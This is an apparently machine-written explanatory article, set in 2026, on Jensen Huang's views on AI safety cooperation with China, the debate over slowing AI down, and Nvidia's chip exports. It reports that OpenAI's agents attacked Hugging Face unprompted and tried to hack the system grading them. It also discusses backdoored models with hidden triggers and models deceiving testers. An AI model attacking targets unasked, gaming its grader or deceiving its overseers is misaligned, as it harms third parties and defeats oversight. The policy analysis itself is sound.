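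Some evidence supports the argument about security. Anyone can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. UK AISI planned to test K3 once Moonshot published the weights, but a Chinese institute cannot do the same with Mythos. American and Chinese scientists can therefore both study open-weight models, which suits the dialogue Huang asked for in April. Such models are also useful for defence. The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that Hugging Face relied partly on them to fight off OpenAI's agents.

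But engineers who examine a model can't read it line by line as they would a program's source code. K3's weights are 2.8 trillion numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them what the model will do. When Huang spoke, Moonshot had not yet released the weights, though it had promised to do so by 27 July. Huang's answer about backdoors covers a model that secretly sends data to China, because a sandbox can block that. It does not cover a model that behaves normally until a particular word or situation triggers it to, for example, write code with a deliberate weakness, because that code leaves the sandbox when a customer uses it.

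Jane Street, a trading firm that sponsors Patel's podcast, ran a small test of how hard such triggers are to find. It used about 20,000 hours of chip time to train hidden triggers into three language models and challenged listeners to discover them. Some contestants tried comparing a model with the version it came from, but nobody solved all three. A public contest is weak evidence about what a well-funded security agency could find, and someone who downloads a finished model may not have a clean earlier version for comparison. The House committees also warned in November that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests may miss. Inspection cannot yet rule out hidden triggers in Chinese models, but that does not show that the models contain them.

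### Distillation

Huang's customers OpenAI and Anthropic also objected to Chinese models, accusing Chinese rivals of distilling American ones by training on their answers. Collecting answers for training looks much like heavy use by a customer, but American companies usually forbid it in their terms of service.

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on the day of the interview that the administration was looking for stolen American technology in Chinese models and might respond with sanctions. He cited "watermarks" of American models inside Chinese ones. Huang told Axios that learning from AI and from other sources of knowledge "is fundamental to intelligence". He said that companies should face consequences if they violate contracts or privacy, but that Washington should target the misconduct, not the models.

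His distinction is reasonable, because a ban on K3 would punish an American startup that uses it and do little to the people who collected the answers. But the distinction leaves out the labs' worry that a competitor could cheaply acquire much of what an expensive model does. A lawsuit for breach of contract in another country is a weak remedy for that.

It is uncertain how much of China's progress distillation explains. The House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help to supply the data. But distillation cannot fully explain K3, because Moonshot evidently did a lot of training of its own. Cunningham estimates that K3's initial training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations, more than twice as many as LongCat's, assuming it used as much text as LongCat did.

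If the committees are right, though, Huang's April argument that China could build a Mythos anyway is weaker. A developer that depends on copying can follow closely behind a frontier model, but it will have trouble reaching a new ability first, and even more trouble when the American company keeps the model private, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why K3 did poorly in hacking tests. This is a guess, but a plausible one, since American models often refuse hacking requests and so provide few answers to copy.

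The dispute also makes the dialogue Huang wants harder to start, because it strengthens American fears that safety exchanges will help Chinese developers train better models.

### What the tests of Chinese models found

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 within a week of its release and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the top American models, a figure from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The most serious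 stage lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The best American models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, while K3 did not reach it in any.

The other part was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. TechInformed cautioned in *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* that the result did not show how reliably K3 could attack real companies, because the network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

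These results count against another claim Huang made to Axios. He wanted Anthropic to offer Mythos to everyone, and said that withholding it achieved little because open models were available anyway. The open models were not close substitutes in July, but GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox showed that this did not last. So the restriction on Mythos probably gained some months, much as Patel had said it would.

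K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the test does not show how K3's safeguards compare with theirs. CAISI (2026) did compare GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of American models, with mixed results. GLM-5.2 also helped to develop attacks, and it refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but it seemed harder to trick or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however good they are. The freedom Huang praised, to put any guardrails one likes on a downloaded model, also lets people remove them.

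Huang preferred to make models safe by releasing them, testing them and fixing them quickly. This can work for a model that stays on its developer's servers. According to Tom's Hardware, the US government restricted exports of Mythos and Fable 5 in June, and Anthropic got access restored after adding a filter that blocks the models from identifying software flaws. Moonshot could add a similar filter only to its own service. UK AISI acknowledges that open weights have real benefits, but says the options of withdrawing or restricting a model are "lost permanently" once it is published.

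The same limit applies to the agreement Huang wanted in April. A company with a closed model can watch for forbidden uses and cut off the customers responsible, but a company that publishes its model's weights has to act on the agreement before it releases them.

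## Huang and the September 2026 dispute over slowing AI down

A month before he called in London for work with Chinese developers, Huang was arguing with two of his customers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. They wanted the industry to slow down, and Amodei hoped China would eventually join, but Huang wanted AI development to speed up. His call for cooperation on safety therefore meant that people in both countries should compare ways of making AI safe while continuing to build it, without slowing down.

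### What set off the dispute

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic boss Amodei calls for AI slowdown*. Coxon thought AI might cause human extinction within ten years, 凤凰网 reported. The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) reports that a few days later Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down, possibly with other labs. On 12 September Amodei published an essay proposing a plan for a slowdown.

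In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models had become good at helping to build the next models. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Amodei feared that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets without being asked to, and had tried to hack the system that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that Anthropic had had less severe incidents of its own.

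This was a change from January, when Amodei wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that even a substantial slowdown was untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going and nobody could make them stop. By September he thought extra time had become much more valuable. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 to study the risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something real to study, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is a good reason to want more time, but it does not answer his January objection that nobody could make authoritarian countries slow down too.

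### Amodei's plan and Altman's support

Amodei called his proposal "pacing". Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

Under the plan, each frontier company would first give a team of independent evaluators employee-level access, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Government supervisors sometimes work inside banks in much the same way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they could, taking into account how hard it is to check compliance.

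Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman backed the essay on the day it appeared and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he said the shift towards safety would have downsides but would be worthwhile because it would maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. He also said that pacing AI development did not mean stopping it.

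Amodei wanted a government waiver before companies coordinated their pace, because competitors who jointly limit what they produce risk breaking American antitrust law. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI down, in a complaint based on such public remarks. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October Altman was saying that AI's benefits justified accepting some harm and that a gap with Anthropic over regulation remained.

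Some critics distrusted the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected to Anthropic's call for the labs to set joint standards (Ingham, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*). The suspicion is reasonable, since a limit on new models helps whichever company already has the best one. But it is a stronger argument against letting the leading companies write the limits in private than against having limits at all.

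Nobody had yet defined the limits. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, pointed out that the industry had to decide whether a "paced" company would restrict its models' abilities, the amount of compute it uses, or how it divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) adds that companies would then need a way to evaluate compliance, and the government would have to stop any company from defecting.

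In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed legislation that would include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and described the international step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable.

### Huang's answer

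On 15 September, three days after the first essay, Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce interviewed Amodei and then Huang in the same keynote at Dreamforce, the company's San Francisco conference. "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," Huang said (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). This put him on President Trump's side of the argument. Huang believes that companies do not have to choose between safety and speed, that they can take their time over a release until they are confident in the product, and that market forces will punish those who get it wrong.

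Congress was considering several bills at the time. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, had sponsors from both parties. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to restrict, pause or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown if a system showed signs of catastrophic loss of control, according to 华尔街见闻's *黄仁勋：AI安全无需新立法，市场力量已足够* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and others wanted to suspend work on superintelligence until there were federal rules for reviewing its safety.

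That same week, at a summit King Charles had convened in Scotland, Huang told leaders that the industry must put safety first. "If it's not ready, just hold it back," he said. *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents* (Betz, 2026) noted that he also projected a doubling of Nvidia's chip sales. He told CBS that developers should go "as fast as we can" and that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasted this with his statement only weeks earlier that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements do not really conflict, because Huang thought a company that had lost control of its work should slow down, but did not believe that the industry as a whole had lost control or that the company's rivals should have to slow down as well.

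Huang gave his fullest account to Ezra Klein of The New York Times, in a podcast published on 23 September. He said the Hugging Face break-in had revealed two engineering problems. One was containment, because the testers had not isolated the agents properly. The other was alignment, which he described as telling software which ways of reaching its goal are off limits. Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that Huang then went further than most opponents of regulation would. If the labs said they had no way to contain their experiments, he told Klein, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down".

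This is stricter than anything in Amodei's plan, but it depends on a condition that no lab will admit to meeting. Huang also didn't say who "we" are. If OpenAI insists that its agents are under control, someone else must be able to determine that they aren't and order a halt. The Kill Switch Act would give a government department that power. Huang could reply that courts can already order a company to stop doing something dangerous, but someone usually has to sue first, and a swarm of agents can do a lot of damage before a judge considers the case.

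Huang's advice to hold back a product, the rule he repeated most often in September, also falls short because it covers only the last stage of development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved, so a decision not to release them would have come too late. Recursive self-improvement also takes place inside the company. A lab could follow Huang's rule, release nothing for a year, and still use its best model to build a much more powerful one. Huang did ask for containment, which addresses part of this problem.

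He also wanted companies to put much more work into verification, which here means testing whether a product works as intended, not checking whether a country keeps an agreement. He told Klein that Nvidia devotes about 80% of its effort to verification and 20% to design, whereas most AI labs put 80% into capability. He expected the labs to reverse that balance and thought the compute they used for evaluation could grow tenfold.

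If a lab with a fixed budget followed Huang's proposal, its spending on capability would fall from 80% to 20% of the total, which Amodei would probably welcome. To keep capability spending where it was, the lab would need a budget four times as large, and much of the increase would go on chips. The proposal would therefore lead to either a large slowdown or large chip sales for Nvidia, and Huang plainly expected the second. The comparison with chips is also a little generous to AI, because Nvidia's engineers check a design against a detailed specification, and nobody has written one for how an AI agent should behave in every situation it may meet.

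At a Korea Society gala in New York on 28 September, Huang argued that safety improves along with capability. The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang — AI Safety and Development Must Accelerate Together* (2026) reports his example that later versions of ChatGPT make things up less often because the technology advanced. Cars likewise gained automatic emergency braking as they improved in other ways. He is right about many everyday faults, since a more capable model misunderstands fewer instructions. But capability also makes deliberate misbehaviour more effective. The agents at Hugging Face were dangerous because they were good at hacking, and better models would have made fewer mistakes during the attack.

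### Who decides that a model is ready

Klein objected to trusting the labs to police themselves. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model wants it to be safe enough to sell, and its managers will tend to interpret ambiguous test results favorably. They may also lack the information to judge whether a test is safe. OpenAI ran an unsafe test in July believing that its agents were isolated.

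Huang partly accepted the point. He told Klein that he supported third-party safety auditors, and at the Korea Society he proposed external auditors, review boards and professional evaluation, like those in aviation and the car industry. He and Amodei were fairly close on this, since both accepted that a developer should not be the only judge of its own work. Amodei's evaluators would see more, because they would work inside the company and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product.

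They differed on what should happen when an auditor finds a problem and the company disagrees. Huang favored applying existing law. "I'm saying that we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it," he told Klein, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026), and he said companies that release unsafe products may face civil and even criminal liability. Liability makes companies careful about harms they can foresee and pay for. It works less well for a disaster on the scale Amodei described, because the company responsible might go bankrupt long before compensating everyone.

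The industries Huang chose as models don't support his case against new rules either, because their auditors get their influence from the law. In the United States, the aviation regulator must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. American carmakers certify their own cars, but against detailed federal standards, and the government can order a recall. A federal standard has required seat belts in new cars since 1968.

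Musk suggested that the leading companies test each other's models before release. Competitors would have good reason to look hard for faults, but they might also exaggerate them or use their access to learn from the models. That last risk would be a particular worry if Chinese companies took part.

More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter arguing that competition makes it very hard for any one developer to slow down alone. Huang did not accept this. "These are companies with agency," he told Klein, and he could not believe that the American public was pushing them to release untested products. He was right about the public. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an explainer on the forum LessWrong, cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. But the employees were talking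 about pressure from rivals. If Anthropic holds a model back for six months and OpenAI does not, many of Anthropic's customers will leave, even if the public wanted both companies to wait. Anthropic would still be free to hold the model back, as Huang said, but it would lose customers by doing so, and the most careful company would lose them most often.

Huang replied more bluntly to people who feared much worse. Klein mentioned that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, put the chance of AI destroying society at 10%. Huang called this irresponsible and unscientific, and recalled that Hinton had once advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. The forecast behind that advice was wrong, which is a good reason not to take Hinton's 10% too literally. But it isn't evidence that the chance is zero, and someone would need even more confidence to claim that.

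### What a slowdown with China would need

At the Korea Society, Huang said that people may slow themselves down if they wish but should not impose a slowdown on others. Under this approach, rivals could slow down only in ways that a competitor could exploit.

A side that slows down alone can gain only as much time as its lead before the other catches up. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead of Chinese ones and halve their speed while the Chinese carry on as before. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 14 months. In that time the Americans have done seven months' worth of work at the old speed, so they have gained seven months. If they slow down less, the lead lasts longer, but the gain is the same. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models, the best of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, which is less than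 the year or two Amodei wanted.

This simple calculation assumes that China's speed does not depend on America's. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, they would also slow down once they had fewer new American models to copy, and the United States could gain more time, though no one knows how much. Amodei also hoped that export controls would preserve the lead. Even so, a slowdown as long as he wanted probably requires China to take part.

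For China to take part, the two sides must agree on what to limit, which American companies had not managed among themselves, and set the limit at a level both can accept. Each must then be able to verify that the other is complying, using methods that Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, describes as still at an early stage. Each also needs a way to respond if the other cheats.

A game with made-up numbers shows why the checking is so important. Each side chooses to slow down or race, and the table lists what each choice is worth to the side making it.

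| A side's own choice | If the other slows | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Each side scores one point more by racing than by slowing down, whatever the other does. So both race and get 1 point each, although both would prefer to slow down together and get 3. A promise to slow down does not help, because each side would gain by breaking it. But if each can quickly see when the other starts racing, and would respond by racing too, any gain from cheating is short-lived. The choice is then between 3 points each if both slow down and 1 each if both race, so it can make sense for both to slow down.

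China's foreign ministry first responded to Amodei's essay by calling such warnings fearmongering, which Singer took as a sign that China feared the United States wanted to contain its economic development. Amodei's own terms make that fear hard to dispel, since he wanted China to accept limits while the United States kept withholding chips. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses him of agitating for an AI cold war and quotes him as telling CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China". The law professor Peter Salib (2026) makes a more practical criticism in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. He argues that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual one. Such a threat may be the only way to get Beijing to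 negotiate, but it would also confirm Beijing's suspicion that the United States wants to contain China's development.

### What talking can do without limits

The dialogue Huang wanted avoids nearly all of these problems because it doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. Scientists can explain how they isolate an AI agent during a test without agreeing on how powerful the next model may be, and their companies don't need an antitrust waiver because they aren't limiting production.

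The best argument for this kind of cooperation is that it can begin now, while a joint slowdown may be years away or never happen. It can also prevent harm if it keeps a Chinese developer from repeating OpenAI's mistakes. Researchers who meet regularly learn whose results they can rely on, which would help if their governments later wanted to negotiate limits and needed experts both sides trusted.

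The best argument against relying on it is that talking without agreeing to limits leaves the incentive to race unchanged. In the game above, both sides can have excellent conversations and still score one point more by racing. The conversations could even speed up the race, because a company that can contain its agents better may feel safe building stronger ones. Huang would consider that a success. Amodei fears that capability is outrunning control, so his judgment would depend on which of the two improved more.

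But talking can also change the numbers in the table, because they depend on what each side believes. Suppose that Chinese and American developers both become convinced that a model which escapes control would hurt the country that built it as much as anyone. Winning the race alone might then be worth only 2 instead of 4. A side that expects the other to slow down would then do better by slowing down too, getting 3 instead of 2. If it puts the chance of the other slowing down at *p*, it expects 3*p* from slowing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so slowing is better whenever *p* is above one half. Each side still needs reassurance but no longer needs near certainty, so fairly rough methods of checking might be good enough.

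Singer thought China's position might well change as its companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. A research dialogue could make that happen sooner. Chinese scientists might doubt an essay by the head of an American competitor, but if an American colleague described an experiment to them, they could repeat it on their own models.

Whether a dialogue has this effect depends on what the participants bring to it. If researchers share evidence of agents deceiving their testers, limits might be easier to agree on later. Huang told Klein that labs unable to contain their experiments should shut down, but he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. A Chinese developer who agreed with him on both points would have good reason to exchange containment methods but little reason to accept a joint slowdown.

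## Nvidia's chip sales to China and Huang's resignation

Huang's call required nothing of Nvidia, and if it improved relations with Beijing, it might have helped the company sell chips in China again. Critics therefore suspected him of using AI safety to regain access to the Chinese market. By December 2026, senators were accusing him of this more harshly in person and asking how many Nvidia chips had reached China despite the rules. He answered them as chief executive, because the board had reinstated him on 23 November, eleven days after he resigned.

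### What Washington allowed, and when

In October 2022, the Biden administration began requiring a license to export to China any AI chip that combined high calculating speed with fast links to other chips, as Nvidia's A100 and H100 did. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, which had slower links, for Chinese customers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023, the administration dropped the link criterion and judged chips mainly by their speed, which ruled out the A800 and H800 too.

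Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has only about 15% of the H100's calculating speed but very fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. According to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, Nvidia designed the H20 to fall within the export limits, but the Trump administration barred it in April 2025, and officials said three months later that they would approve licenses. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

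In December 2025 President Trump went much further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the H200 as Nvidia's second-best AI chip. It is nearly seven times as fast as the H20. The US government would get 25% of the proceeds, which Trump called a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The label matters because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a January 2026 rule put the decision into practice. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse a license for such chips, but now had to consider each application on its merits.

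This decision makes the controls harder to defend as a safety measure. If an H200 would help China build a dangerous model, a payment to the US Treasury would not reduce that danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* notes that in the same month Congress was considering new limits on China's remote access to advanced chips, and calls the combination mixed signals.

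A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent remote access to one, for example by paying a data centre in Malaysia to run its training there. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* listed such third-party computing among the parts of the supply chain that remained open to China. The Commerce Department moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China.

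The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". To get this number, one multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it works on. For an H100 that is about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

That limit is low, given that Meituan used more than 50,000 Chinese chips to train LongCat, a model well behind the frontier. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass the chips on, though it exempts many American companies operating in those countries.

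The rule could affect China more than any decision about direct sales, because ChinaTalk estimates that chips located abroad and used remotely are the largest source of Chinese compute. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) expected the rule to hurt the companies that train models on those chips. The effect will depend on enforcement, since a seller has to know who the final customer is, and a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary or a middleman with an innocuous name.

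### From 95% to zero

Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero, and blamed American policy. Nvidia's annual reports can't confirm the 95% because they give revenue from China, including Hong Kong, but not market share.

| Year to January | Revenue from China | Share of Nvidia's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
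| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |

The figures include gaming chips and go by the customer's billing address, so they are only a rough guide to AI chips. Still, they show that Nvidia's Chinese sales almost tripled in the two years after the first controls. In May 2025 Huang said that the company's share had fallen from 95% to about 50% over four years. Sales could rise while Nvidia's share fell because the Chinese market was growing quickly. Until the spring of 2025, the controls had slowed Nvidia's growth in China somewhat but had not driven the company out.

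The rest of the fall came suddenly, when Washington barred the H20. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. It sold no H20s to customers in China in the following quarter and only about $50 million worth in the quarter after that, although Washington had by then reversed its decision. Huang's "zero" was close to the truth for AI chips, though Nvidia still had revenue from its other business in China.

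But Beijing had a large part in this. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and in September the regulator told the largest ones to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product made for China, according to the Financial Times. In January 2026, Reuters reported first that customs officers were refusing H200 chips and then that the government had approved a batch for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

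A Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China by late February (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Nine months later, the company's forecast excluded Chinese data-centre compute, according to secwatch.observer.

Huang's account therefore omits the Chinese government's share of the responsibility. American rules made Nvidia's chips for China weaker and its deliveries unreliable. Beijing took advantage of this to push Chinese companies towards Huawei, and kept doing so when better American chips became available. Nvidia would therefore not regain its 95% market share even if Washington lifted all its controls.

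### Megaspeed and the chips that arrived anyway

Investigators suspect that chips also reached China through companies in third countries that bought them legally and then shipped them on. The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean Nvidia customer.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official chronology. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company's premises with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

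A week before that statement, the New York Times described a less orderly process. In the excerpt quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), Commerce's investigators had been working for months when the inquiry suddenly stopped. Slashdot's headline links this to an intervention by Nvidia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) instead attributes the pause to prosecutors, and adds that no charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed had been reported by 11 November.

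These accounts can be reconciled, because prosecutors often ask other agencies to stand back so that parallel interviews don't damage a criminal case, and companies often contact the department investigating them. Democrats in Congress are now trying to find out whether Nvidia's contact caused the halt, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). The joint statement doesn't help much, because it mentions neither a pause nor any approach from Nvidia. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that the affair has exposed divisions inside the administration over the alleged transfers.

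Nvidia has a conflict of interest in policing the rules, because it earns as much from a chip that ends up with a smuggler as from any other. At the H100's release price, the smuggled compute in Epoch AI's median estimate would have cost about $22 billion. That figure is too high, because newer chips provide the same compute for less money, and the estimate itself is uncertain. Even half that amount would be a lot of business to turn away on suspicion. Nvidia's list of approved buyers in Asia is evidence that it did turn some away.

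In May 2025, Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips. This public reassurance was wrong, and his company had a great deal at stake in the matter. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records that same month, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. Huang may not have known about the request when he spoke.

### The resignation and the return

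Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, and gave no reason. Five days later the board's new chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that Huang had left voluntarily after disclosures about personal conduct that did not meet the company's standards, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026).

Jensen Huang reportedly had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang of Megaspeed. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that American intelligence believed China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her to spy on him.

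In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang says that he never gave her sensitive or confidential information, that he did not believe she was a spy, and that the US government never briefed him about her. Officials have not published the evidence behind the reported assessment. It remains unproven that she worked for Chinese intelligence, that she obtained anything of value, or that the relationship affected Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. A committee of Nvidia's independent directors is investigating, and the company says the investigation will be completed.

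The board did not wait for the result. On 17 November Jones said that it had no intention of bringing Huang back and had hired a firm to find a successor. Six days later the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Nvidia said the board was satisfied with his candour and, based on "input from senior levels of the United States government", confident that he posed no national security risk. Colette Kress went back to being only finance chief.

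That input came from an administration with strong views. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump telephoned Huang twice while he was out of office, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. Trump called the decision to reinstate Huang "correct and proper" when Nvidia announced it (Xinhua, *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director*, 2026). The officials may well have had good grounds for their confidence, but outsiders cannot treat the government's assurance as independent, because it is investigating a former Nvidia customer and licenses the company's exports.

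Nvidia has also changed how it oversees its exports. It now has a board committee for national security and export controls, is looking for its first chief compliance officer, and has created the post of vice president of global intelligence. The effect of these changes will depend largely on whether the people in these roles can stop a profitable sale.

### Huang before Congress

Huang had declined an invitation to testify at a public Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11th. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that a man with time to fly to a meeting with Xi Jinping should find time for Congress (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). When he instead dined privately with Republican senators, she asked in another statement on the committee's site whether he had been lobbying them to kill bipartisan bills.

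In December, Huang could no longer avoid testifying. House members questioned him behind closed doors for more than eleven hours on December 1. Lawmakers said afterwards that his testimony differed from that of Nvidia's general counsel, according to an ABC News headline. On December 3, he appeared publicly before the Senate committee.

The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that advanced American chips were reportedly going to Chinese-owned companies and that Chinese developers were using others remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He wanted to stop both. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also includes Warren's opening remarks. She said Huang had "spent years boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security, and accused him of lying to the public and to investors to justify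 selling chips to China.

Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, Mollman and Feldman report, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. In a narrower written statement, he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". This concerns what people at Nvidia believed, so it would be true even if customers had diverted a great many chips, as long as nobody at the company had realized it. He also said he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. That is compatible with the "no sell" decision of June 2025, since a company may drop a customer as a precaution, but it does not show what his staff suspected or whether they told him.

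The inquiries will continue. Senators raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia's directors, and the committee authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### Do chip controls help or hinder safety talks?

Supporters of the controls think that restricting chip sales makes talks more useful. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, calls the controls important for preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages. Patel's argument about gaining time to prepare is a safety reason for keeping them. The controls also let Washington offer China more chips in return for safety commitments that it can check, an exchange that would be impossible if China could already buy whatever it wanted.

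Such a bargain requires Beijing to want the chips and to trust Washington to keep delivering them. American policy has done little to create that trust. The US government barred sales of the H20 and allowed them again within three months. It also allowed sales of the H200, the best thing it had to trade, in return for a share of the revenue and no safety commitment. For much of the time since July 2025, Beijing has told companies to do without the chips. Chinese developers' heavy use of foreign data centres suggests that they want the compute more than their government admits. Any leverage the United States still has now comes largely from the November rule on remote access.

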